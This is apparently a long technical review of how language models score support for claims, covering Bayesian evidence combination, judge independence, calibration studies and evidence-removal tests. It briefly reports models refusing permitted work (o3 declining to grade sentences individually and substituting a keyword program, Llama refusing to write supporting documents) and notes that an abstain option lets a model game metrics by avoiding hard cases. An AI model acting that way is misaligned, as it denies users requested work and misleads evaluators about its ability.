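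More evidence also makes it less likely that the evidence as a whole is misleading. *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003) describes a result by Alan Turing about evidence made up of many small pieces. Turing measured the weight of evidence in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On this scale, the invitation is worth about 11. If the total weight follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation is about three times the square root of its expected value. With an expected weight of 9 decibans in favour of the truth, the evidence points the wrong way about 15% of the time. With 36 decibans, it does so about 2% of the time. Good called Turing's result "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics" because it shows how easily evidence can mislead.

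The scoring prompt of GUM, the system in the wedding example, covers both the amount of evidence and how direct it is, so it mixes Keynes's weight with something closer to a likelihood ratio.

### Combining two scores

GUM once merged two claims scored 0.6 into one scored 1.0. To check such a step, suppose that two observations bear on the same claim, that each alone would give it a probability of 0.6, and that they are independent. Independence here means that once it is known whether the claim is true, one observation says nothing further about the other. The likelihood ratios then multiply, which gives

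combined odds = (odds from A × odds from B) / odds before.

A probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5. If the claim started at 0.5, its initial odds were 1, so the combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the probability is 0.69. If it started at 0.1, the initial odds were 1/9, the combined odds are 20.25 and the probability is 0.95. The lower starting point gives the higher result because each observation must have been much stronger to lift the claim to 0.6. If the claim started at 0.8, each observation counted against it, and together they lower its probability to 0.36.

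Two scores of 0.6 therefore can't be combined without knowing the claim's prior probability. No finite likelihood ratio can make an uncertain claim certain, so a merged score of 1.0 can at best be a rounded value. If 1.0 stands for any probability of 0.95 or higher, merging the two scores into it is defensible when the prior was about 0.1 or lower.

Even this overstates the support if the observations share a source. Good explains that the weight of the second observation must be calculated given the first, so using the same evidence twice adds nothing. Good's example is a jury that treats being on trial as evidence of guilt, when the evidence in court overlaps with the reasons for the charge. Similarly, a calendar entry that software created from an invitation adds almost no evidence beyond the invitation itself. If the overlap is complete, the score should stay at 0.6. If the overlap is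 partial and the second observation multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 13.5, a claim that started at 0.1 reaches 0.82 instead of 0.95.

The result is also too high if the merged claim is broader than the ones it replaces. Suppose the evidence makes it 95% probable that recipes have distracted the user at least once, and that if they have, there is an even chance that they do so regularly. The probability that recipes regularly distract the user is then about 48%. Varied evidence gives broad claims more support. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finding a gene in tigers and elephants supports "all mammals carry it" more than finding it in tigers and lions, because the agreement is more surprising. By the same reasoning, distraction on different days and during different tasks would be better evidence of a habit than two incidents in one afternoon.

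Sanders and Van Durme (2026), in *Bonsai*, present a system that uses probability theory to score compound claims. It splits a claim into parts A and B, scores them against retrieved observations O, and multiplies:

P(A and B | O) = P(A | B, O) × P(B | O).

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's parts penalises detailed answers. Ten parts with a conditional probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of only 0.60. This is correct for judging whether every detail is true but inconvenient for comparing a long answer with a short one, so Sanders and Van Durme averaged the scores for those comparisons. They acknowledge that an average doesn't sufficiently penalise an answer with one very improbable part. If one of the ten parts drops to 0.1, the average is still 0.87, while the product is 0.06.

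To score each part, Bonsai has a model write an initial probability and adjust it for one observation at a time. The starting point may be a summary of those same observations, so the score could count some evidence twice. But on 3,600 ambiguous images, this procedure matched people's probability judgements more closely than simpler prompts or a trained classifier did.

### When a rating repeats the original mistake

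Independence also determines how much a rating adds to a claim. Suppose a model reads 100 emails, claims for each one that the user accepted or declined an invitation, and misreads ten. If it rates the claims from those same readings, it will find all 100 well supported, because each claim agrees with its reading. Only 90 are true, the same number as before the rating. This happens even if the model doesn't tend to favour its own output.

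Now suppose a separate judge reads the original emails and approves the claims that match its own reading. The judge also misreads ten emails. Whether these are the same ten emails determines how useful its approval is.

| Rater | True claims approved (of 90) | False claims approved (of 10) | Approved claims that are true | Likelihood ratio of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same reading | 90 | 10 | 90.0% | 1.0 |
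| Judge that repeats six of the ten misreadings | 86 | 6 | 93.5% | 1.6 |
| Judge whose misreadings are independent | 81 | 1 | 98.8% | 9.0 |

The independent judge reads the emails no more accurately than the original model, and it wrongly rejects nine true claims. Its approval is informative because its mistakes are mostly on different emails from the original model's. A more accurate judge would also help, but accuracy alone doesn't show how much information a judge adds.

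A separate judge is independent in the relevant sense if, given whether a claim is true, the judge is no more likely to be wrong when the original model is wrong. The judge needs the original record to have a chance of being independent. If it receives only the original model's transcript of a screenshot, it inherits any misreadings in that transcript. It should also assess the claim before seeing the original model's reasoning.

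A fresh call to the same model can meet both conditions and still fail, because the same ambiguous phrase may mislead the model again. A different model is more promising, but models with similar training may share weaknesses. Researchers can check this by giving both models records with known answers and counting how often both misread the same record. If each model independently misreads 10% of the records, both should misread about 1%, so a much higher rate would suggest shared weaknesses.

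Independence doesn't help if the record itself is false, as with the phishing email, which could mislead any number of careful judges.

A claim can have strong support in a faulty transcript and none in the screenshot. Whether a shared misreading makes the support score wrong therefore depends on which one counts as the observation.

### What a test against truth measures

When researchers compare support scores with the truth using the Brier score, they treat the scores as probabilities. If a claim's probability given the observations is p and the rater writes s, the expected Brier score is

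p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)².

This is lowest when s equals p, which explains why a rater who judges support perfectly can still score badly against truth.

The comparison is harmless if the prompt asks for the probability of the claim and the goal is to test those probabilities. It also does little harm to rankings if all the claims were about equally plausible before the evidence, because stronger evidence then always means a higher probability. The scores may need rescaling to match the outcomes, but their order is right, so the AUROC is unaffected.

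The comparison is misleading when the claims differ in initial plausibility, as they do in a user model that mixes obvious facts with speculative inferences. Suppose a rater measures likelihood ratios perfectly and converts each to the probability the claim would have if it had started at 0.5. The suit claim gets 0.93 and the computer claim 0.67. Their expected Brier scores are 0.52 and 0.11, which average 0.31, worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 for both. A rater who reports the claims' probabilities, 0.40 and 0.995, averages 0.12. The first rater also ranks the two claims in the opposite order from their probabilities, which would lower its AUROC.

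A rater who never looks at the observations can also do well on a test against truth. For example, a rater who gives "uses a computer" a 0.99 because most people with email accounts use one will do very well on that claim. Researchers can detect this by removing the observations and checking how much worse the scores become.

### Judging a hypothesis from a given text

Natural language inference is a long-standing task that comes closer to rating support directly. The rater reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2020, Chen and colleagues introduced uncertain natural language inference, which replaces these categories with a probability. The premise corresponds to the observations and the hypothesis to the claim, although the rater didn't write the hypothesis.

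*Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) extends the task to audio and video. It defines the score as the probability that a hypothesis is true "given only the presented evidence, rather than its real-world truth", so a plausible claim without support in the premise should score low. This differs slightly from a conditional probability. A video about an earthquake has no bearing on whether Paris is in France, so the probability of that claim given the video stays close to 1, but under the definition its score should be low. The annotators could use general background knowledge but not look up the answer, so their judgements probably combined plausibility with support.

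Four annotators labelled 2,526 pairs of videos and claims from ten news events. In a pilot, their agreement reached 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. People can therefore make such judgements fairly consistently, at least with training and shared instructions.

A model with 3 billion parameters, trained specifically to estimate these probabilities, had a mean squared error of 0.057 against human judgements on the text task. Qwen3-VL, which is about ten times as large but was not trained for this task, had an error of 0.075. On video, the errors were 0.078 and 0.105. Qwen3-VL's low scores were particularly unreliable on video, since people gave the claims in its lowest score band an average probability of about 0.6. The mean squared errors measure distance from human probabilities, so they aren't comparable with Brier scores against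 true or false outcomes.

Without the premise, the trained model's accuracy on yes-or-no judgements fell from 74.6% to 46.5% on video, so it clearly relied on the videos. On a separate set of audio clips, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 71.6%, still well above chance. The model could apparently guess some of those answers from the wording of the hypotheses, so its high accuracy on the audio clips is only partly evidence that it judges support well.

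### Do stated probabilities behave like probabilities?

Reading support scores as probabilities also assumes that the numbers a model writes fit together. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, cite their own 2025 finding that models' stated degrees of belief violate basic axioms of probability. One way to test this is to split a question into cases. If a model gives a formal dress code a probability of 0.5, and says that the user needs a suit with probability 0.9 if the dress code is formal and 0.1 if it isn't, its overall probability for the suit should be

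0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

If it writes 0.40 when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent, even though no single one of them is obviously wrong.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 (at minimal and high reasoning effort), using four medical diagnosis tasks. The models were typically much less consistent than a statistical model fitted to the true probabilities, and none was always the best. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

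Yamin and colleagues mainly asked whether the probabilities a model states explain its decisions. In separate prompts, they gave a model the same patient information and asked either for the probability of a condition or for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability captures all the information about the diagnosis that the model uses in its decision, then someone who already has the probability shouldn't be able to predict the true diagnosis any better by also seeing the decision.

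Adding the decision to the stated probability did help predict the diagnosis in all 16 combinations of model and task, according to the paper's statistical test. In a second analysis, it reduced the prediction error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15.2% for Llama. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the effect. A model can thus act on information that its stated probability leaves out, although the stronger models left out little.

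Yamin and colleagues also tested whether higher stated probabilities went with decisions better suited to patients who have the condition. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and only one, Llama on the fever task, clearly violated the pattern. The stated probabilities can therefore help predict what a model will do, even when they don't obey the probability axioms. But the models were judging diagnoses, not claims they had already written and argued for, so self-ratings may be less reliable than these results suggest.

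Models have more trouble identifying which evidence influenced their answers. Freedman and Toni had eight model settings choose between pairs of options, such as drugs described by their efficacy, safety and two other attributes. From many such choices, Freedman and Toni inferred how much each attribute influenced a model, which let them predict 80.4% of its choices on new pairs. The attribute the model named as most important matched the inferred one 61.0% of the time. A fresh call to the same model, which scored how decisive each attribute was, did about equally well, at 61.3%. Some mismatches may come from the inference method, which mispredicted about a fifth of the choices. Still, a model's list of the observations behind a claim may only partly reflect what produced the claim.

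## Tests against known answers: how to ask for a score

Most research on models' scores uses questions with known answers, such as trivia or maths problems. A model answers each question and scores how likely its answer is to be correct. Researchers then check which answers are correct and compare the results with the scores, using measures such as ECE, the Brier score and AUROC.

These tests are good for comparing ways of asking for a score, because the right answer is rarely in dispute and researchers can run thousands of questions. A model that writes "95" after almost every answer, right or wrong, may well do the same when it rates evidence. But most of the questions come without evidence, so the model answers from what it learned in training, and the tests can't show whether it would notice weak observations in its prompt. They also compare scores with whether the answer is correct,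 not with how well the evidence supports a claim.

### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a score is to have the model write a number, either with its answer or in reply to a second message. The model can also choose a verbal grade, such as "likely" or "almost certain", which researchers convert to a probability.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. Models produce text in short units called tokens and assign a probability to each possible next token, so researchers can read off the probability of the answer. They can also show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "True". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) describes this method and reports that models can sometimes identify which questions they answer correctly. If a company doesn't reveal token probabilities,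 researchers can ask the same question several times and count how many responses agree.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared these methods on five models. They estimated token probabilities from ten samples per question, because several of the models' developers didn't reveal the real ones. The table shows the ECE for GPT-3.5, where lower is better.

| Method | Trivia | Science exams | Common misconceptions |
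|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples that agree | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Estimated probability of "True" | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Written number, along with the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Written number, in reply to a second message | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Written number, in reply to a second message, after reasoning | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Written numbers for four possible answers | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
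| Verbal grade, converted using a survey of people | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Verbal grade, converted using the model's past accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

The numbers the model wrote with its answer were better calibrated than either estimate from samples. Calibration improved further when the model first listed four possible answers and gave each a probability. A support prompt could similarly have the model list rival explanations before giving the score, for example that the wedding guest already owns a suit.

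Written numbers mostly improved the level of the scores rather than their order. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate a model is if it answers only the questions it is most confident about, which depends only on the order of the scores. On this measure, where higher is better, GPT-4 got 0.937 on trivia with written numbers and 0.950 with agreement among samples. Written numbers were clearly better only on the questions about misconceptions, at 0.622 against 0.462. A system that only ranks claims may therefore gain little from written numbers.

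Token probabilities can also refine a grade. In an example from Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, a model grades an article from 1 to 4, with probabilities of 0.3 for a 4 and 0.1 each for a 3 and a 2. The remaining probability belongs to tokens that aren't grades. Dividing by the total of 0.5 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the weighted average is

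4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.4,

where the model would most likely have written a 4. The average separates articles that would otherwise tie.

Thelwall and Yang had GPT-4o-mini grade the quality of 96,800 journal articles this way, and compared the results with the average research quality of the departments that the articles came from. The weighted average correlated slightly better with this benchmark than the model's usual grades did. Asking the model to write out a percentage for each grade worked much worse. More than half of the replies gave the same list of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. The study is about research quality, but its results are a reason not to treat a written distribution as a report of the model's actual uncertainty.

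Token probabilities aren't available for every model. According to Burleigh's *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), Anthropic doesn't reveal them, and OpenAI disables them for reasoning models such as GPT-5.4.

Repeated sampling works with any model, but ten samples cost ten times as much as one and give scores only in steps of 0.1. For support scores, having the model draw conclusions from the same emails ten times shows whether it would make the claim again, while having it repeat only the rating shows how stable the score is. Neither detects a mistake the model makes every time, such as taking a phishing email for a genuine receipt, because all ten answers agree.

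The meaning of a score also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes between confidence before reasoning, which is about whether the model can solve the question, and confidence after reasoning, which is about whether the particular answer it gave is right. In the wedding case, an early score would measure whether the emails are enough to tell if the user needs a suit, while a late score would measure how well they support the claim that the user needs one.

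GUM has the model argue for the claim before giving a score. Tian and colleagues found that reasoning first made little difference to how well calibrated GPT-3.5's written scores were. Thelwall and Yang cite a 2025 finding by Fu and colleagues that having ChatGPT justify an answer raises its stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. But Thelwall and Yang's own results suggest that a model grades articles better if it can discuss them first. Reasoning first may therefore improve a model's judgement while also making it overconfident.

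### What each scale loses

A scale from 0 to 100 is less precise than it looks, because models use few of the possible values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, maths and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Two claims that both score 95 may therefore have quite different support.

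Models still tend to write round numbers when the scale is unusual. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 0 to 73, 71% to 83% of the scores were multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave a number clearly outside the range 21% of the time. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' scores stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. A written score therefore partly reflects which numbers the model tends to write.

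Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. They measured how much of the available information about right and wrong answers a model's confidence captured, where 1 means all of it. GPT-5.2 got 0.95 on the 0–20 scale, 0.92 on 0–100, 0.90 on 0–10 and 0.84 on 0–5. The other models also all did best on 0–20. But part of the difference may come from the measure, which counts a score as confident only if it is above 90% or 95% of the scale. With the 90% cut-off, 91 out of 100 counts as confident but 9 out of 10 doesn't. The result is a reason to try 0–20, but weak evidence that GUM's scale from 1 to 10 is worse than 0–100.

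Anchored grades describe each level in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses five, from very low to very high confidence, based on the evidence and the agreement among scientists. Anchors would help with GUM's prompt, which explains only scores of 8 and above. Their main drawback is that many claims get the same grade. Wang and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence in several formats. Its AUROC on maths problems rose from 0.74 with low, medium and high to 0.79 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.82 with probabilities in steps of 0.05.

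Grades are also hard to convert to probabilities, because a model may not use words the way people do. In the table above, converting GPT-3.5's grades using the model's past accuracy instead of a survey of people reduced the ECE on science questions from 0.166 to 0.064.

None of these scales separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims it doesn't mention. If an email says "I already own a suit", the claim that the user needs to rent one should get a 1 out of 10, but it might get the same score if no email mentions clothes. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) used a scale from −1 for refuted to 1 for fully supported, with 0 for no support. GPT-4o-mini rated about 150,000 claims from Wikipedia biographies on this scale, and most scores were close to 0 or 1. About 27% of the rated claims in the body of the articles scored 0 or lower against the sources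 they cited. A score of 0 can still mean either that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against the claim cancels out.

A separate "cannot assess" option is for evidence the rater can't judge, such as an unreadable screenshot. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) similarly has a group for substances it considers "not classifiable". But a claim without a score drops out of the Brier score and AUROC, so a model could look better by avoiding hard cases. In their multiple-choice test, ffrench-Constant and colleagues dealt with this by counting a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. For support scores, researchers could report how often a model uses the option and check those cases separately.

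### How recent models use their scores

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong and colleagues found that models were generally overconfident and that most of their stated confidence scores were between 80% and 100%. According to Burleigh, the study's AUROC was 0.513 for GPT-3, close to chance, and 0.627 for GPT-4.

Newer models separate right from wrong answers better, but most still concentrate their scores on a few high values. In the tests by Dai and Wang, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 in 68% of its responses and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right in 85% of those responses. Its overall AUROC was still 0.88, so a few values can be enough to separate right from wrong answers fairly well.

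Reasoning models seem to use more of the values on the scale. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 91.4% of the scores from models without reasoning training were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. It also reports that overconfidence grew as questions became harder, because the scores didn't fall as fast as accuracy.

Two studies are more relevant to support scores because the models answered from material they were given. That material determined the right answer, so a correct answer was also a supported one. Burleigh had three small models read conversations between students and a maths chatbot, decide whether each student had met a criterion, and state the probability that the decision was correct. The answer key for the 2,100 decisions was the majority view of three experts.

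| Model | Distinct scores used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 36 | 0.757 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.678 |

A wider range of scores didn't guarantee better ones, since GPT-5.4 nano used the most values and came second. All three models were less confident about conversations the experts disagreed on, which suggests that their scores partly reflected how clear the evidence was.

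These numbers still aren't support scores, because a model that is 95% sure a student failed the criterion writes 95, when the support for "this student met the criterion" should be low. If the numbers are read as probabilities, the support score is the number itself when the verdict is "met" and 100 minus the number when it is "not met".

In the other study, Sánchez had models answer 41 questions from invented financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, so a cut-off of 90 would have filtered out none of them. Its confidence averaged 98.5, but 82.9% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more. Their average confidence was 94.5, and 94.8% of them were right. It scored 20 answers between 80 and 89, and only 65% of those were right.

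The grading made the models look somewhat more overconfident than they were. For example, it could mark "$8.4M" wrong when the answer key had "$8.4 million". In a harder version with irrelevant documents mixed in, 72% of wrong answers from six models had a confidence of at least 80. Provisionally correcting the grading lowered that share to about 50%.

### Screening scores before using them

*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) argues that researchers should check whether a model's self-reports contain any information before interpreting them, as psychologists do with personality questionnaires. Twenty models answered 524 questions. After most answers, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it.

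A model failed the screening if, for example, it kept at least 95% of its wrong answers, withdrew at least half of its correct ones, or withdrew correct answers more often than wrong ones. Four models failed: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B. Even among the 16 that passed, the average correlation between keeping an answer and being right was weak, at 0.18, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

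Cacioli treats this correlation as independent evidence that the screening works, because it averaged −0.20 among the four models that failed. But three of those models failed because they withdrew correct answers more often than wrong ones, which necessarily makes the correlation negative, so the comparison is partly circular.

The average also combines very different results. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was −0.80, while the other three models' were close to zero. R1's result is still informative, because reversing its choices would give the best signal of any model in the study. R1 may have misread the options, or they may have been recorded incorrectly.

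Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure may come from the yes-or-no format. Its choices to keep or withdraw answers were unrelated to whether it was right, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that its written probabilities had the joint best Brier score of 15 models, 0.103. A model that is 70% sure of one answer and 95% sure of another may sensibly keep both, so its choices don't show the difference in confidence. The screening should therefore use the same format as the application. For support scores, this means testing the model on claims whose support is known, including some that lack the decisive observation, and checking that those claims get lower scores.

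Reasoning training had opposite effects in two pairs of related models. R1 withdrew 94.6% of its correct answers, compared with 8.6% for DeepSeek V3.2, which lacks the reasoning training. Qwen 80B Think kept 97.4% of its wrong answers, while the version without reasoning kept 78.2%.

### Predicting experts' confidence in climate statements

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models can predict how confident experts are in a scientific statement. They collected 8,094 sentences from IPCC reports, each ending with a confidence grade in brackets. They removed the grade from 300 of the sentences and asked models whether it was low, medium, high or very high.

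This is closer to a support score than most tests, because the experts' grades describe the evidence for a statement, not the model's confidence in its own answer. But in the main test, the model saw only the statement, so it had to rely on the wording or on what it remembered about the research.

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts' grade 48.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three people without expertise in climate science averaged 36.2%. A much smaller language model trained on the other sentences reached 53.7%. OpenAI's o3 refused to grade all the sentences individually and eventually wrote a short program that looked for certain words, such as "suggest" for medium confidence. The program was right 40.7% of the time, so the grades can partly be predicted from the wording alone.

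The researchers also varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning. Its accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, rose to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 sentences, each figure has a margin of error of five to six percentage points, so the early gain may be chance. More worryingly, the grades were on average 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens.

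The pattern was similar for 1,053 substances and exposures that the IARC has graded for cancer risk. Reasoning lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 62.4%, and the model's overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6%. However, the overconfidence figures are hard to interpret because Lacombe and colleagues explain how they converted grades to numbers for the climate data but not for the IARC data, and it is unclear where "not classifiable" belongs on a scale of confidence.

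More reasoning can improve scores. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort, and was 0.121 with high effort. Their test included calculations and spatial puzzles, where reasoning can reveal the right answer, but reasoning can't reveal which grade a panel of experts chose. Rating supplied evidence probably falls between these two kinds of task, because a model can check each step from the observations to the claim but can't supply missing observations by reasoning.

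Letting the models search the web raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models are limited more by access to evidence than by their ability to reason about it.

But the search could have found the answers. The test sentences are quoted verbatim from public reports that print the grade right after each sentence. Lacombe and colleagues discuss the possibility that the models saw these reports in training, but don't describe any step to keep the search from retrieving them. They also don't report which pages the models retrieved, so we can't tell from the study whether the search found the grades.

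The jump is so large that the model likely found the published grades. A model that weighed the underlying studies would still have to guess where a panel drew the line between medium and high confidence, and Lacombe and colleagues suspect that even climate experts might do poorly at that. A fair test would block the IPCC reports and every page that quotes them, or use statements whose grades aren't yet public. Without such a test, the 89.3% doesn't adequately show that models can judge the strength of evidence once they have it.

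### Training models to give calibrated scores

Developers can also train models to give better scores. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues added a Brier term to the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

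R = z − (c − z)².

A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer with the same confidence costs 0.81, while a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 costs only 0.01. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p² − (c − p)².

This is highest when c equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It also increases with p, so more accurate answers still score higher. With the Brier term alone, a model could get the maximum score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

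Wang and colleagues tested this method, called RLCR, on the model Qwen3-8B. They trained the model on maths problems, then tested it on other maths problems and on new kinds of task, mostly factual questions. They also tried a preparatory stage of their own, CalibSFT.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
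| Reward for correct answers only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

RLCR cut calibration error by more than half on maths but by only a third on new tasks, where the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69. On the new tasks, the training mainly made the model less overconfident, and its confidence scores became only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

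Even after the training, the model kept writing the same few high numbers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns only from the scores it writes. The less often it writes a score, the less the training can change how often it does so. For example, a model that writes 0.95 almost every time gets little training on 0.4, even when 0.4 would earn more reward.

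CalibSFT addresses this by first training the model on examples with a wide range of scores. The target score for an answer is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the result of this attempt, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 30 of 50 attempts succeeded, the target is 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. From wrong answers, the model learns only the score, not the reasoning. On its own, this stage nearly halved the calibration error on new tasks but lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, so the scores matched actual success rates more closely but were worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Combining it with RLCR improved both measures.

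*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after calibration training, most of the model's remaining errors came with low confidence, so a confidence cut-off could filter them out.

These rewards are poorly suited to training support scores because they depend on whether an answer is correct, and a model can answer correctly from background knowledge alone. Training a model to score support would require labels for support itself, or examples in which the evidence is missing or misleading, as in training with noisy passages.

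## Experiments that change the evidence

The most direct way to check whether a score depends on the evidence is a fixed-claim test, in which researchers give a model the same claim several times with different observations and see whether the score changes accordingly. They don't need to know whether the claim is true, and the claim's initial plausibility can't distort the comparison because it is the same every time.

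### Five versions of the evidence

Five conditions are enough for a basic test. The table applies them to the claim that the wedding guest needs to rent a suit. Its two columns give illustrative scores for two prompts, one about how well the observation supports the claim and the other about how probable the claim is, starting from 0.05 as before.

| Condition | Observation | Support | Probability |
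|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The user writes "I have to rent a suit for the wedding" | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Indirect | A wedding invitation | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Irrelevant | A train timetable | 0 | 0.05 |
| None | Nothing | 0 | 0.05 |
| Contradicting | The user writes "My old suit still fits, so I'll wear that" | 0 | 0.01 |

The order of the scores matters more than their exact values. Direct evidence should score higher than indirect evidence, irrelevant evidence should score the same as none, and contradicting evidence should never score higher than none. Combinations of evidence are also informative. Adding the timetable to the invitation should leave the score at 0.40, and adding the message about the old suit should lower it.

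The test also needs negative scores or a separate label for contradiction. Models can confuse contradiction with a lack of evidence. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, reports that a naive judge treats evidence that doesn't mention a claim as evidence against it. Its prompt therefore includes a rule, with three worked examples, that such evidence must be labeled "insufficient" and never "refuted".

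A rater can fail the test by scoring too high or by not changing its scores when the evidence changes. Rescaling could correct scores that are too high but in the right order, such as 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50, but not a score of 0.90 in all five conditions.

Each existing experiment covers some of these conditions, and most record a verdict or a stated confidence instead of a support score.

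### Taking the evidence away

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match to the fixed-claim test. A model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It decides whether the sentences support the claim, refute it or don't contain enough information, and cites the sentences it used. The researchers then delete the cited sentences and ask again, up to four times. In one example, a model cites the first sentence as support for "Queen is a British rock band formed in London". Once that sentence is deleted, the model should answer that there isn't enough information, but models often repeat the verdict and cite an unrelated sentence or none.

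The table shows how much of each model's initial accuracy on claims about facts from Wikipedia remained after the deletions. A model that relied only on the evidence would retain 0%.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Left after one deletion | Left after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
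| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with evidence removed | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The figures after one deletion are hard to interpret because a document may support a claim in several places. If a model cited one of two supporting sentences and only that one is deleted, it should keep its verdict. The figures after four deletions are better evidence of verdicts that don't change when support is removed. Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence. This conclusion is stronger than their numbers justify, since three of the four models lost more than half of their accuracy after a single deletion.

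Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate but almost completely insensitive to the evidence. A standard accuracy test would have shown only the improvement. However, the training examples always included the decisive evidence, so "not enough information" was never the right answer. The model may have learned not to give that answer, which is a different fault from relying on memory.

The remedy was to train the model on each claim twice, once with the full document and the correct verdict, and once with the supporting sentences removed, where the correct answer was "not enough information". This also worked on scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims that weren't part of the training, where the model kept at most 8% of its initial accuracy after one deletion. On climate claims, however, initial accuracy was 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that has learned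 to abstain will sometimes do so when the evidence is sufficient.

Verdicts can also stay the same when the evidence is changed rather than removed. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had Llama 3.1 write supporting, refuting or neutral documents about a claim, then used those documents to search for evidence. About half of the evidence found was unique to each perspective, but the final verdicts were largely stable. This result is weaker than it seems, because different evidence can justify the same verdict. Llama also sometimes refused to write a supporting document for a claim it judged false, so its own judgment influenced which evidence the search found.

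### When the model already has an opinion

A model's prior knowledge can distort its support ratings in two ways. It may call a true claim supported when the passage doesn't support it, or reject a supported claim because it believes the claim is false. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in 13 models used as judges. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. The reference corresponds to the observation, and the candidate to the claim.

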